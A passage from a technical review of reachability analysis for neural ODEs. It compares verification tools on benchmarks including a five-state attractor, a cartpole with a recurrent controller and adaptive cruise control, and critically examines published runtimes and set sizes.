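To bound the linearisation error in a block with n states, CORA needs a bound on every second derivative $\partial^2 f_i / \partial x_j \partial x_k$. Ignoring symmetry, there are n³ of these, which is 8 for two states, 27 for three, 64 for four and 125 for five. Each bound requires interval arithmetic on a formula that involves the hidden neurons. The zonotope also grows with n. At the limit in NNV's tutorial, 20 generators per dimension, it has 20n generators, and multiplying them all by an n × n matrix takes about 20n³ multiplications.

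Measured runtime grows somewhat faster than n³. On the oscillator, the fixed-step zonotope runtime rose 13-fold from two states to four, roughly as n^3.7. Polynomial zonotopes also require third derivatives, of which there are n⁴, and their fixed-step runtime rose nearly eightfold from two states to three. Three data points are too few to establish a scaling law, and the number of states predicts runtime poorly across different benchmarks. NNVODE took 404 seconds for one second of simulated time on the 12-dimensional cartpole, slightly less than for the four-state oscillator.

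Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is linearising over smaller regions, which reduces the error in each step. The second is Koopman linearisation, which replaces the nonlinear system with a linear one that has more states but whose reachable sets are easier to compute. The linear system usually only approximates the original, so a sound verifier would also have to bound the difference.

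In TNODEV, Sayed and colleagues use a mixed-monotonicity method that needs bounds on only the n² first derivatives. However, TNODEV gets its initial flowpipe from CORA, so some of the growth in computation with dimension remains unless coarse CORA settings are good enough for that first pass.

### A hardness result in five dimensions

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove limits that apply to every algorithm, though for a narrower problem. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they construct a ReLU network that carries out the machine's computation when its output is repeatedly fed back as input. The network has four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer.

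The first coordinate stores the machine's tape to the left of its head as a number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. The second stores the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, and the third is scratch space. The fourth starts at zero and becomes permanently positive if the network reads an invalid digit. A verification problem needs this check because it starts from a box of inputs, almost none of which encode a valid tape.

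Bournez and colleagues then interpret the network's layers as steps of a numerical solver for a neural ODE. This takes a fifth coordinate, because their argument requires leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, instead of ordinary ReLU. The problem is to decide whether any solver trajectory from a convex starting set enters a convex target set within T steps. Its difficulty depends on how the problem specifies T:

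| Time limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T in unary, as a row of T marks | NP-complete |
| T in binary, so that 20 digits can describe a million steps | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed starting point in polynomial time, but no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For a NEXP-complete problem, no polynomial-time algorithm exists. For the last row, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

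The theorem covers functions f that are Lipschitz and piecewise affine and that may change from one unit of time to the next. The solver uses Lie-Trotter splitting, which alternates between two simpler equations, with a step size of 1. The theorem does not cover the exact continuous flow, which can differ considerably from this crude approximation. Bournez and colleagues also leave open the cases in which f stays the same over time or uses tanh, and the random networks above have both properties.

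A simpler construction makes the role of the solver clearer. Take dx/dt = N(x) - x and apply Euler's method with a step size of 1:

$$x + \big(N(x) - x\big) = N(x).$$

Each Euler step applies the network once, so the hardness results for repeated networks also hold for Euler's method with only four states and a fixed f. The exact solution moves gradually from x towards N(x) and in general does not reproduce the repeated network.

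Discretised trajectories matter in practice because a deployed neural ODE runs on a numerical solver. Zeqiri and colleagues' GAINS, for instance, analyses a solver with discrete steps. Bournez and colleagues prove that exact yes-or-no answers are hard to compute for specially constructed networks, but they go too far when they present this theorem as the reason verifiers slow down with longer integration times. NNVODE and TNODEV can answer "unknown", and the theorem does not rule out computing a loose but sound enclosure quickly, even in many dimensions.

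### Seventy-two states on a graphics processor

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, present DiffReach, which computes such enclosures on a graphics processor. It uses Taylor models but limits their size. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 35 coefficients in 4 variables, 455 in 12 and 67,525 in 72. DiffReach keeps at most

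$$c + Az + B\,\tau z + I,$$

where z contains the n state variables and time, τ is time, and I is the error interval. A and B each have n(n + 1) entries, which is 156 for 12 states and 5,256 for 72. Products of two state variables go into the error interval. If the equation contains a neural network, DiffReach uses CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output between linear functions of its input. These bounds have the same form as the linear part of the Taylor model, so the enclosure keeps track of how the coordinates depend on one another.

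On an RTX 4090, DiffReach took 0.140 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 states and 0.198 seconds, or 41 per cent longer, for six coupled quadrotors with 72 states. The GPU processes many matrix entries at once, so the extra arithmetic adds little time until the hardware is fully occupied. For the six quadrotors, simulated for 2 seconds, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large in the position coordinates as those from 100,000 sampled trajectories.

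These timings appear to be for known physics, not learned dynamics. The 12 states match the paper's standard quadrotor equations, whereas its learned quadrotor model has only three states, for position. DiffReach accepts neural ODEs, but 0.198 seconds is not a timing for a 72-state neural ODE, and it can't be compared directly with NNVODE's times from a 2017 desktop processor.

Shen and Chou also compare DiffReach with immrax, a toolbox for interval and mixed-monotone methods, on the quadrotor equations. Immrax was slightly faster, but up to 95 per cent of its runs ended in sets of infinite volume because the numbers overflowed. Its results were still very loose when the initial set was divided into 64 parts. TNODEV uses a related method and could have a similar problem on systems with as many states.

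Splitting takes little extra time on a graphics processor because it processes the cells in parallel. In one test, eight cells reduced the volume of DiffReach's set from 91.9 to 27.6 while the runtime rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The benefit was smaller for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 states, where 512 cells reduced the computed range of the hand's horizontal position from 0.84 to 0.74. Sampling gave a range of 0.48.

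Longer horizons remain difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median reachable-set volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42 per cent of runs whose sets became infinitely large. Splitting the three orientation angles into eight cells reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of such runs to 24 per cent.

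## The five-dimensional fixed-point attractor

The fixed-point attractor has as many states as the largest random networks but much simpler equations. It is a continuous-time recurrent network, a group of neurons whose states decay on their own while the outputs of other neurons push them up or down. Sayed and colleagues trace the model to a 1995 paper by Beer on small networks of this kind. Musau and Johnson proposed it as a verification benchmark in 2018. Its equation is

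$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \tau x + W \tanh(x), \qquad \tau = -10^{-6}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0_{2\times 2} & A \\ 0_{3\times 2} & BA \end{pmatrix},$$

where A is a 2 × 3 matrix and B a 3 × 2 matrix. The symbol τ usually stands for a time constant, but here it is a rate, and a state with no other input would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to decay to 37 per cent of its value.

The zeros in W make the problem easier than its five dimensions suggest. Write y for the first two states and z for the other three. Then

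$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \tau y + A\tanh(z), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \tau z + BA\tanh(z).$$

Neither equation contains tanh(y), so the first two states influence nothing but their own slow decay. Multiplying the first equation by B and subtracting it from the second also cancels the tanh terms:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(z - By) = \tau\,(z - By).$$

The three components of z - By therefore shrink by only 0.001 per cent in 10 seconds, so uncertainty in them hardly shrinks either, even though the system is called an attractor. A trajectory can nearly stop within that time, but where it does so still depends on its starting point.

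### Three horizons in 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran the benchmark over three time horizons with an input uncertainty of 0.01. The times are in seconds:

| Horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | over 7,200 | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 s | over 7,200 | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 s | over 7,200 | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |

Flow\* failed even on the shortest horizon, which took only 50 steps of 0.01 seconds. It was set to polynomial orders of 8, 20 and 30 for the three runs. A full polynomial in time and five initial coordinates has 3,003 coefficients at order 8 and about 1.9 million at order 30. JuliaReach again used order 5 in time and order 1 in the initial state, so it needed at most 36 coefficients.

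GoTube took 13 to 14 seconds for each additional second of simulated time, as expected from a tool that simulates samples. NNVODE's runtimes are harder to explain. They grew in proportion to the horizon from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but extending the horizon from 2.5 to 10 seconds added only 0.9 seconds of runtime. At the earlier rate, it would have added about 20.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't explain why NNVODE's runtime per simulated second fell, and their list of settings omits NNVODE's. The runtime probably didn't fall just because the trajectories settled down and became easier to enclose, since NNVODE used fixed time steps here and most of the calculation in a step is the same whether or not the state is moving. CORA may need fewer attempts per step once the motion slows, but that is unlikely to cut the runtime per simulated second by a factor of 20. JuliaReach's runtime per simulated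 second rose after 2.5 seconds, so the system did not become easier for every tool.

A longer time step in the last run is a more likely cause. A step about 3.5 times as long would be enough, and the settings of Flow\* and JuliaReach did change with the horizon. A one-off delay of 4 seconds in the middle run, for example while CORA derived formulas, could also have produced this pattern, since a straight line through the first and last times gives 2.6 seconds for the middle horizon. The published numbers don't show which explanation is right, and they are poor evidence that NNVODE scales well to long horizons.

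### Does the box beat the star?

In their 2026 comparison of single reachability calls, Sayed and colleagues start from a box that extends 0.01 in each direction from (0, -0.58587, 0.8, 0.52323, 0.7):

| Tool | Set | Geometric mean width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | Box | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| NNV 2.0 | Star set | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| CORA | Zonotope | 0.022 | 12.34 |

They conclude that TNODEV's box is about 1.3 times tighter than NNV 2.0's star set, and that CORA's zonotope is 1.4 times tighter than the box. These ratios compound over five dimensions, so NNV 2.0's volume is 4.2 times TNODEV's, and TNODEV's is 4.7 times CORA's.

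As on the spiral, CORA's volume is that of the zonotope itself, while NNV 2.0's is that of the box around its star. The star could therefore be smaller than TNODEV's box, even though the box around the star is larger.

The first conclusion still holds for boxes. TNODEV's box contains the true reachable set, so the tightest box around that set has a mean width of at most 0.030. The box around NNV 2.0's star has a mean width of 0.040, so the star must extend well beyond the true set in at least one coordinate, whatever its volume. Whether a set fits inside a box-shaped safe set depends only on its range in each coordinate.

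The model is a single nonlinear ODE block, so NNV 2.0 gets its set from CORA's zonotopes and converts it into a star without loss. The excess therefore isn't an inherent weakness of star sets. NNV 2.0 and CORA use the same underlying method here, and their different runtimes suggest different settings.

CORA's lead over TNODEV is less certain, because it comes from comparing the true volume of CORA's zonotope with the volume of TNODEV's box. Because of the structure of W, each of the first two states ends at its starting value plus a shift that depends only on z, apart from the tiny decay. This shift slants the set without changing its volume. If the shift varies by as much as the state's initial width, the state's range doubles. If this happens to both states, the surrounding box has four times the volume of the set, and its mean width is $4^{1/5} \approx 1.32$ times as large. The reported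 ratio between TNODEV and CORA is 1.36, so a box around CORA's zonotope might be only slightly smaller than TNODEV's box.

TNODEV does well here partly because mixed monotonicity, its method for bounding a box with one larger simulation, needs no corrections on this system. For different coordinates i and j, the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is

$$W_{ij}\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(x_j)\big),$$

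which always has the same sign as $W_{ij}$. Each lower limit therefore follows

$$\frac{dl_i}{dt} = \tau l_i + W_{ii}\tanh(l_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \Big( \max(W_{ij}, 0)\tanh(l_j) + \min(W_{ij}, 0)\tanh(u_j) \Big),$$

and the equation for the upper limit swaps l and u. The method could skip CORA's rough initial flowpipe altogether, because W already gives every sign. What remains of the excess comes from replacing the set with an upright box at every instant, and the sets here turn much less than those of the spiral.

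### Splitting the initial box

The safe set that Sayed and colleagues chose for this benchmark is a box with these limits:

| State | Safe range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | -1.29 to -1.23 | 0.06 |
| $x_2$ | -0.70 to -0.59 | 0.11 |
| $x_3$ | -0.75 to -0.72 | 0.03 |
| $x_4$ | 0.35 to 0.38 | 0.03 |
| $x_5$ | 2.38 to 2.46 | 0.08 |

The geometric mean of these widths is 0.054, so TNODEV's first box would fit if volume were all that mattered. It nevertheless extends past the safe set in at least one coordinate, and TNODEV had to split the input:

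| Rule | Iterations | Verified cells | Verdict | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17 | 9 | SAFE | 53.78 |
| MSIR | 9 | 5 | SAFE | 34.50 |
| ING | 3 | 2 | SAFE | 53.78 |

The naive rule cuts the widest side, but all five sides of the initial box are equally wide. If it breaks ties by choosing the first coordinate, it starts by cutting $x_1$ and $x_2$, which narrows only the ranges of those two states. MSIR avoids this by weighting each side by its influence, which is only one millionth for $x_1$ and $x_2$. ING moves the cell and measures how the output width changes, and it also finds no effect for these two coordinates. ING needed only one cut, its best result on any of the six benchmarks.

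The naive rule and ING both have a reported time of 53.78 seconds, although their workloads were very different. This is probably a copying error, and ING's time is the more suspicious one given its number of bounding calls. With two verified cells in five dimensions, ING makes 3 ordinary calls and 5 extra ones for its single decision. The naive rule took 3.2 seconds per call and MSIR 3.8, so ING's 8 calls should take roughly 25 to 31 seconds. ING might then have been the fastest rule on this benchmark, but Sayed and colleagues use its reported time to argue that MSIR is the better compromise.

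As on the tanh spiral, these times per call are about ten times the single-call time, which here is 0.32 seconds. The single-call time may be shorter because it excludes the CORA flowpipe. Sayed and colleagues write that a call requires a Jacobian bound, the assembly of a correction matrix and one simulation, but they do not mention the flowpipe that the Jacobian bound depends on. If the flowpipe accounts for the difference, a complete TNODEV call takes longer than NNV 2.0's 2.16 seconds.

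### Following only the boundary

The boundary runs on the spiral started only from the edges of the input set. This works because trajectories never cross, so running time backwards recovers each one's starting point. The map from initial to final states is therefore a *homeomorphism*, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Such a map sends the boundary of a closed, bounded set to the boundary of its image, and the interior to the interior. The images of a box's faces therefore form a closed surface around all the other states the system can reach from the box.

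A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so a five-dimensional box has ten, each a four-dimensional box with one coordinate fixed at its lower or upper limit. The tool encloses the image of each face separately. If all ten enclosures lie in a box-shaped safe set, so does the whole reachable set, because a box has no holes. Proving that the system avoids an unsafe region requires another check, since the region could lie entirely inside the reachable set without touching its boundary.

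The argument can fail for discrete layers. A layer that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), which equals |x|, maps the interval [-1, 1] onto [0, 1] but sends both ends to 1, so following only the ends would miss every other output.

According to Sayed and colleagues, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang et al., 2024) combines this idea with CORA's zonotopes for neural ODEs and other invertible networks. Yap, at New York University, describes an algorithm for general differential equations that covers the final set with boxes that exceed it by at most a chosen ε in each coordinate. An alternative version uses a related idea and covers only the boundary of the final set. None of the neural ODE tools compared so far has such an accuracy guarantee.

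Checking only the boundary saves less work as the dimension grows. Cutting each side of a square into four gives 16 cells, of which 12 touch the boundary. The same cuts in five dimensions give 1,024 cells, of which 992 touch the boundary, so a verifier that skipped the interior would avoid only 3 per cent of the calls.

### Nine methods on one system

*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, published in a 2026 workshop volume, tests boundary propagation on the spiral and the attractor. The table lists the attractor results from the December 2025 slides by Sayed and colleagues, at a final time of 2 seconds. The sizes again appear to be areas relative to the true set, here for projections onto three pairs of coordinates:

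| Method | $x_1, x_2$ | $x_3, x_4$ | $x_4, x_5$ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary only | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 2.52 | 8.74 | 2.43 | 11.98 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single step | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed monotonicity, intermediate times | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 25.41 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary only | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 7.06 |
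| Sampled-data version, single step | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 | 1.34 |
| Sampled-data version, intermediate times | 18.92 | 43.64 | 5.50 | 48.06 |
| Sampled-data version, boundary only | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 | 12.76 |

All three versions of mixed monotonicity produced the same sizes. Using intermediate times tightens the box only by reducing the corrections, which are already zero here. The boundary version, which halved the box on the spiral, doesn't help here because $x_1$ influences no other state. On the face where $x_1$ has its upper value, the limits of the other four states and the upper limit of $x_1$ evolve exactly as they do for the full box. The opposite face supplies the lower limit of $x_1$. The smallest box around the results for these two faces is therefore the same as the result for the full box, and the other eight faces don't change it.

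CORA's improvement with the boundary is puzzling for the same reason. Fixing $x_1$ does not narrow the true range of $x_3$ or $x_4$, yet CORA's size in that plane fell from 1.11 to 0.99. A sound enclosure also can't be smaller than the true set. The reference area may be slightly too large, or the calculation may have treated the union of the ten sets differently from a single set.

NNV 2.0's set is nearly four times as large as the mixed-monotonicity box in the plane of $x_3$ and $x_4$, and 10 and 36 per cent larger in the other two planes. The single width of 0.040 in the 2026 comparison does not show this kind of imbalance. That comparison probably also used a final time of 2 seconds, because its safe set lies within the ranges plotted on the slides in all five coordinates.

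The boundary runs took 8.5 times as long as the full-set runs for mixed monotonicity and 8.3 times as long for CORA, about what their number of faces would suggest. In their slides and poster, Sayed and colleagues claim that single-step mixed monotonicity is 131 times faster than CORA on this system, but that ratio compares one call on the full set with CORA's ten boundary calls. When both methods use the full set, the ratio is 16. In the abstract, they call the method particularly suited to high-dimensional applications, but the larger of their two test systems has five states, two of which affect no other state.

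The sampled-data version bounds how the final state depends on the initial state, so it encloses the set in a box only once, at the end. On the spiral, this reduced the relative size from 24.59 to 12.14. Adding intermediate times raised it back to 23.24, because the method encloses the rotating set in a new axis-aligned box at each one. On the attractor, the single-step sampled-data sets were 4 to 18 times as large as those from ordinary mixed monotonicity. This is probably because the sampled-data version must bound how all the states' effects on one another accumulate over 2 seconds, whereas the ordinary version needs only the signs of the entries of W.

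## The cartpole with a recurrent neural controller

A cartpole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In this benchmark the controller is also a small system of differential equations, so the full system has 12 states. A feedback loop connects the cart, the pole and the controller, unlike in the attractor, where two of the five states influenced nothing else.

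Four states describe the physics: the cart's position s and velocity v, the pole's angle θ (zero when upright) and its angular velocity ω. Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, give the equations for a horizontal force F and no friction:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{F + m\ell\,(\omega^2 \sin\theta - \dot\omega \cos\theta)}{M + m},$$

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega, \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + m\ell\,\omega^2\sin\theta}{M+m}}{\ell\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M+m}\right)}.$$

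The cart's mass M is 1, the pole's mass m is 0.1, its half-length ℓ is 0.5, and g is 9.81. The controller is a continuous-time recurrent network, like the attractor, with eight hidden states h. It receives the four physical states p = (s, v, θ, ω) and computes the force:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \tanh(Wp + Vh + b), \qquad F = 10\tanh(Uh + c).$$

So only part of the right-hand side is a neural network. The eight controller equations are neural, the two acceleration equations are ordinary physics with a force term computed by the controller, and the other two are ds/dt = v and dθ/dt = ω. Sayed and colleagues list the cartpole among their pure neural ODEs, but point out in their appendix that it is a mixture. Their version has no output bias c, so either c is zero or the weights differ from the 2020 ones.

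Near the upright position, the equation for the pole reduces to

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} \approx 15.8\,\theta - 1.46\,F.$$

Without a force, a small error in the angle grows roughly like $e^{3.97t}$. If the angle and the angular velocity start with equal uncertainty, the uncertainty in the angle grows to 33 times its initial size after 1 second and about 1,770 times after 2. The controller prevents this growth, so a reachability tool has to capture the controller's effect to produce a tight set.

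### Three cartpoles in 2020

The benchmark comes from the paper that introduced LRT-NG, a sound tool from the group that later built GoTube. LRT-NG simulates the centre of a small ball of initial states and encloses the matrix of derivatives of the current state with respect to the initial state. The norm of that matrix, called the stretching factor Λ, limits how far any other trajectory can get from the centre's. If the ball starts with radius $\delta_0$, its later radius is

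$$\delta = \Lambda\,\delta_0 + \sigma,$$

where σ covers the numerical error in the centre.

If the dynamics stretch the set in one direction, a ball around it also encloses a lot of space outside the set. LRT-NG therefore measures distance in coordinates that follow the stretching, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that their choice of coordinates minimises the ellipsoid's volume, based on the derivatives at the centre. LRT-NG also computes an ordinary ball and keeps only its intersection with the ellipsoid.

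They compared LRT-NG with Flow\* and with CAPD, a library for rigorous simulation that stores sets in rotated coordinates to limit the wrapping effect. Three of their nine test systems were cartpoles. One had a linear controller with no network, one had the recurrent controller above, and one had an LTC network, in which the rate at which a neuron's state decays depends on the other neurons. Each started from a set with radius 0.0001. To make the sizes comparable, the table gives the n-th root of each average volume:

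| Controller | States | Horizon | Time step | LRT-NG | Flow\* | CAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 10 s | 0.001 s | 0.00009 | 0.00091 | 0.00071 |
| Recurrent | 12 | 1 s | 0.00001 s | 0.0063 | failed | failed |
| LTC | 12 | 0.35 s | 0.000001 s | 0.0020 | failed | failed |

A tool fails here if its computed volume blows up before the end of the horizon. With the recurrent controller, neither Flow\* nor CAPD got past 0.135 seconds. With the LTC controller, Flow\* blew up before 0.29 seconds and CAPD before 0.33, while LRT-NG continued to 0.57.

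Flow\*, not LRT-NG, computed the smallest sets on the Brusselator (a model of a chemical reaction), the Van der Pol oscillator and a steered car. On a model of a heart cell, LRT-NG computed the smallest sets with an initial radius of 0.0001, but with a radius of 0.001 its sets were the first to blow up, while those of Flow\* stayed tight to the end. LRT-NG needs one bound on the derivatives that holds over the whole set, and this bound gets looser as the set gets wider, so the method suits the cartpole's tiny initial set.

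Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, then replaced the bound over the whole ball with random sampling and local searches. Their limit on the number of iterations grows in proportion to

$$\ln(1/\gamma)\left(\frac{\delta_0}{r}\right)^{2n},$$

where 1 - γ is the confidence level and r is the smallest radius around a sample that the method can rule out at once. With 12 states, halving r multiplies this limit by $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million. It is a worst case, but it shows why sampling alone does not remove the difficulty of high dimensions.

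GoTube followed and used the recurrent cartpole as its opening example. Gruenbacher and colleagues plot the tubes from LRT-NG and GoTube and state that CAPD and Flow\* failed.

### The 2022 runtimes

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran their four tools on a cartpole over three horizons with an input uncertainty of 0.0001. The times are in seconds:

| Horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
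|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | over 7,200 | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| 1 s | over 7,200 | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| 2 s | over 7,200 | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

JuliaReach was 21 to 29 times faster than NNVODE and 57 to 115 times faster than GoTube. On the spiral and the attractor, JuliaReach and NNVODE had mostly been close in speed.

GoTube took 15 to 18 seconds per time point, and the time points were 0.01 seconds apart. For this cartpole, the example command that Gruenbacher and colleagues publish with GoTube's code uses half as many time points and 95 per cent confidence instead of 99. Those settings would probably have at least halved the runtime, but not brought it near JuliaReach's.

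JuliaReach also computed the smallest sets, while GoTube's disadvantage grew with the complexity of the model. In 12 dimensions, GoTube's tolerance setting of 1.5 alone multiplies the volume of its sets by 130. GoTube may even have had an easier problem, because it starts from a ball, and a 12-dimensional ball of radius 0.0001 has about 1/3,000 of the volume of the box around it.

### Why Taylor models suit this problem

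The initial set is so narrow that each final state depends almost linearly on the initial state. If an initial coordinate varies by 0.0001, its square varies by only 0.00000001, so leaving out the quadratic terms adds little error. JuliaReach's polynomials are again linear in the initial state and have at most 78 coefficients for each of the 12 states. In NNVODE, CORA must bound up to 1,728 second derivatives at every step, although many are zero here.

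JuliaReach's polynomials also keep the 12 initial coordinates as variables throughout the run. If a trajectory starts with the pole leaning further right, the polynomials describe both the larger angle and the controller's stronger response, so the two effects can partly cancel. A zonotope can represent the same relation, but CORA loses some of it whenever it replaces several generators with a box. Without NNVODE's settings, it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

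### What the timeouts show about Flow\*

The 2022 timeouts look like a confirmation of the 2020 failures, but the two experiments differ in almost everything except the size of the initial set:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Recurrent controller, 12 states | Probably the same |
| Initial half-width | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Horizon | 1 s | 0.1, 1 and 2 s |
| Time step | 0.00001 s | 0.01 s |
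| Polynomial order | 2 and 4 on the other systems | 30, 20 and 8 |
| Outcome | Sets blew up by 0.135 s | No result within two hours |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues refer readers to the 2020 paper without saying which of its three cartpoles they mean. The one with the linear controller is unlikely in a comparison of neural ODEs. Of the other two, the one with the recurrent controller is more likely, since GoTube's code includes it as a ready-made benchmark.

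Flow\* ran out of time in 2022, which is unsurprising given its settings. A full polynomial in time and 12 initial coordinates has 203,490 coefficients at order 8, about 573 million at order 20 and about 37 billion at order 30. These are upper limits, because Flow\* doesn't have to store terms that are zero or negligible. But at the highest order, which was used for the shortest horizon, Flow\* failed to complete ten steps in two hours.

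The timeout on the 0.1-second horizon therefore doesn't show that the problem is too hard for Flow\*. If Flow\* itself got close to the 0.135 seconds reported in 2020, it had already covered this horizon with other settings.

The case against Flow\* is stronger at 1 and 2 seconds, because the 2020 run lost accuracy long before then. But that run may not have shown Flow\*'s best performance either. The 2020 paper lists one time step per system, apparently for all the tools, and 0.00001 seconds suits LRT-NG's low-order integration better than a Taylor-model tool. Flow\* needs 13,500 such steps to reach 0.135 seconds, and each one can add to the error interval. JuliaReach reached 2 seconds with Taylor models of modest order, so Taylor models can handle this system. A fairer test would have run Flow\* with an order of about 5 and a step between the two extremes, but neither paper reports such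 a run.

### TNODEV's proof

Sayed and colleagues start the system with the pole at an angle of 0.001 radians and every other state at zero, and allow each of the 12 states to vary by 0.0001. At the final time, the state has to lie in this box:

| State | Safe range |
|---|---|
| Cart position | -0.015 to 0.015 |
| Cart velocity | -0.110 to 0.060 |
| Pole angle | -0.015 to 0.020 |
| Angular velocity | -0.050 to 0.160 |
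| Each hidden state | -0.2 to 0.2 |

Two of TNODEV's three splitting rules led to a proof:

| Rule | Iterations | Verified cells | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (widest side) | 2,037 | 1,019 | SAFE | 2.73 min |
| MSIR (width times influence) | 63 | 32 | SAFE | 56.43 s |
| ING (effect of moving the cell) | 5,000 | 0 | UNKNOWN | 54.03 min |

TNODEV has to split because its boxes can't represent the controller's stabilising effect. A box treats the coordinates as independent, so the bound for the angular velocity combines the largest angle with the force that counteracts it least, even though the controller would respond to that angle with a different force. The computed range of the angle therefore grows by a factor of 33 or more in the first second, at least as fast as it would with no controller.

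This also limits the final time, which the paper doesn't give for the cartpole. If 32 cells fill the initial box, TNODEV made at least one of them with five or fewer cuts. However it distributed those cuts, the computed angle range for that cell after 2 seconds would be at least 0.053 radians wide, but the safe range is only 0.035 radians wide. So TNODEV's final time was shorter than 2 seconds, and may well have been the 1 second used in 2020.

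A tighter tool might not need splitting for this property. JuliaReach took 13.8 seconds on an older computer to enclose 1 second of a cartpole's motion from an initial set of the same half-width. Sayed and colleagues did not run JuliaReach, and they did not check this property with NNV 2.0 or CORA, so there is no direct comparison.

### Which side to cut

An unhelpful cut still doubles the number of cells in the part of the input it affects. Halving every side once gives 4 cells in two dimensions but 4,096 in twelve, so a rule that cuts the wrong sides first wastes far more computation here.

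The cell counts fit this pattern. The naive rule's 1,019 cells are just short of $2^{10}$, and MSIR's 32 are exactly $2^5$, so the typical cell probably took ten cuts under the naive rule and five under MSIR. All 12 sides start with the same width, so if the naive rule breaks ties in coordinate order, its ten cuts went to the four physical states and the first six hidden states, regardless of their influence.

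MSIR distinguishes the coordinates from the start because, when their widths are equal, its scores depend only on the largest derivative with respect to each one. In the equation for ω, the derivative with respect to the angle is 15.8, and the derivative with respect to a hidden state is about 14.6 times that state's weight in U. The cart's position acts only through the controller's input weights. MSIR therefore starts by cutting the angle or a hidden state with a large weight in U, and switches to another coordinate once the cuts have lowered that one's score.

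MSIR needed 32 times fewer iterations but finished only 2.9 times faster. If both runs had the same start-up time and the same time per iteration, each iteration took about 0.05 seconds and start-up took about 53 of MSIR's 56 seconds. The start-up time would include overhead such as searching for counterexamples and preparing the parallel workers.

ING's run supports this estimate. All 5,000 of its cells failed, and each failure led to 12 extra calls. That makes 65,000 calls in 54 minutes, or about 0.05 seconds per call.

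Sayed and colleagues attribute ING's failure partly to these extra calls. But the calls don't count towards the limit of 5,000 iterations, and ING reached that limit with more than half of its two hours left, so the cuts themselves must have been poor. If TNODEV processes its queue in order, ING had cut every cell at least 11 times without verifying any, although five well-chosen cuts were enough for MSIR. The likely reason, as on the linear spiral, is that the cartpole is so close to linear over such a small initial set that moving a cell hardly changes the output width.

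## Adaptive cruise control with a learned vehicle model

The adaptive cruise control benchmark uses a neural ODE to model the vehicles and an ordinary ReLU network, acting ten times a second, as the controller. In the cartpole benchmark, the controller was part of the differential equation. Here it drives the rear car, or ego car, and should hold a speed of 30 m/s but fall back if the lead car gets too close.

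Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the original equations of motion. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, and it responds to a commanded acceleration a:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \gamma, \qquad \frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -2\gamma + 2a - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

The last term, air drag, is only about 0.1 at these speeds. Without drag, γ would move 63 per cent of the way to a in half a second.

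Every 0.1 seconds, the controller receives five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The controller has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and a linear output layer that gives the ego car's command. The car holds this command until the next one arrives.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trained two neural ODEs on simulation data to replace the third equation for both cars. Each network receives the two accelerations and the two commands and outputs the rates of change of all four. One network is linear and the other uses tanh. The equations for position and speed stay as they are, so the full model has eight states.

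The published descriptions of the tanh network disagree about its output. The 2022 architecture table lists ten hidden neurons and a second tanh on the output, whereas Sayed and colleagues (2026) describe a linear output. A tanh output would keep every rate between -1 and 1, but in the original equations the lead car's acceleration initially changes at a rate of -4 when it brakes. Unless the training rescaled the data, the 2026 description is more plausible.

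### Unrolling the loop

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues treat the loop as a GNODE by unrolling it into a chain of layers. Five seconds contain 50 control periods, so the chain alternates between 50 copies of the controller and 50 copies of the ODE block, which has an integration time of 0.1 seconds. The chain has 300 discrete layers, counting the output layer of each controller copy.

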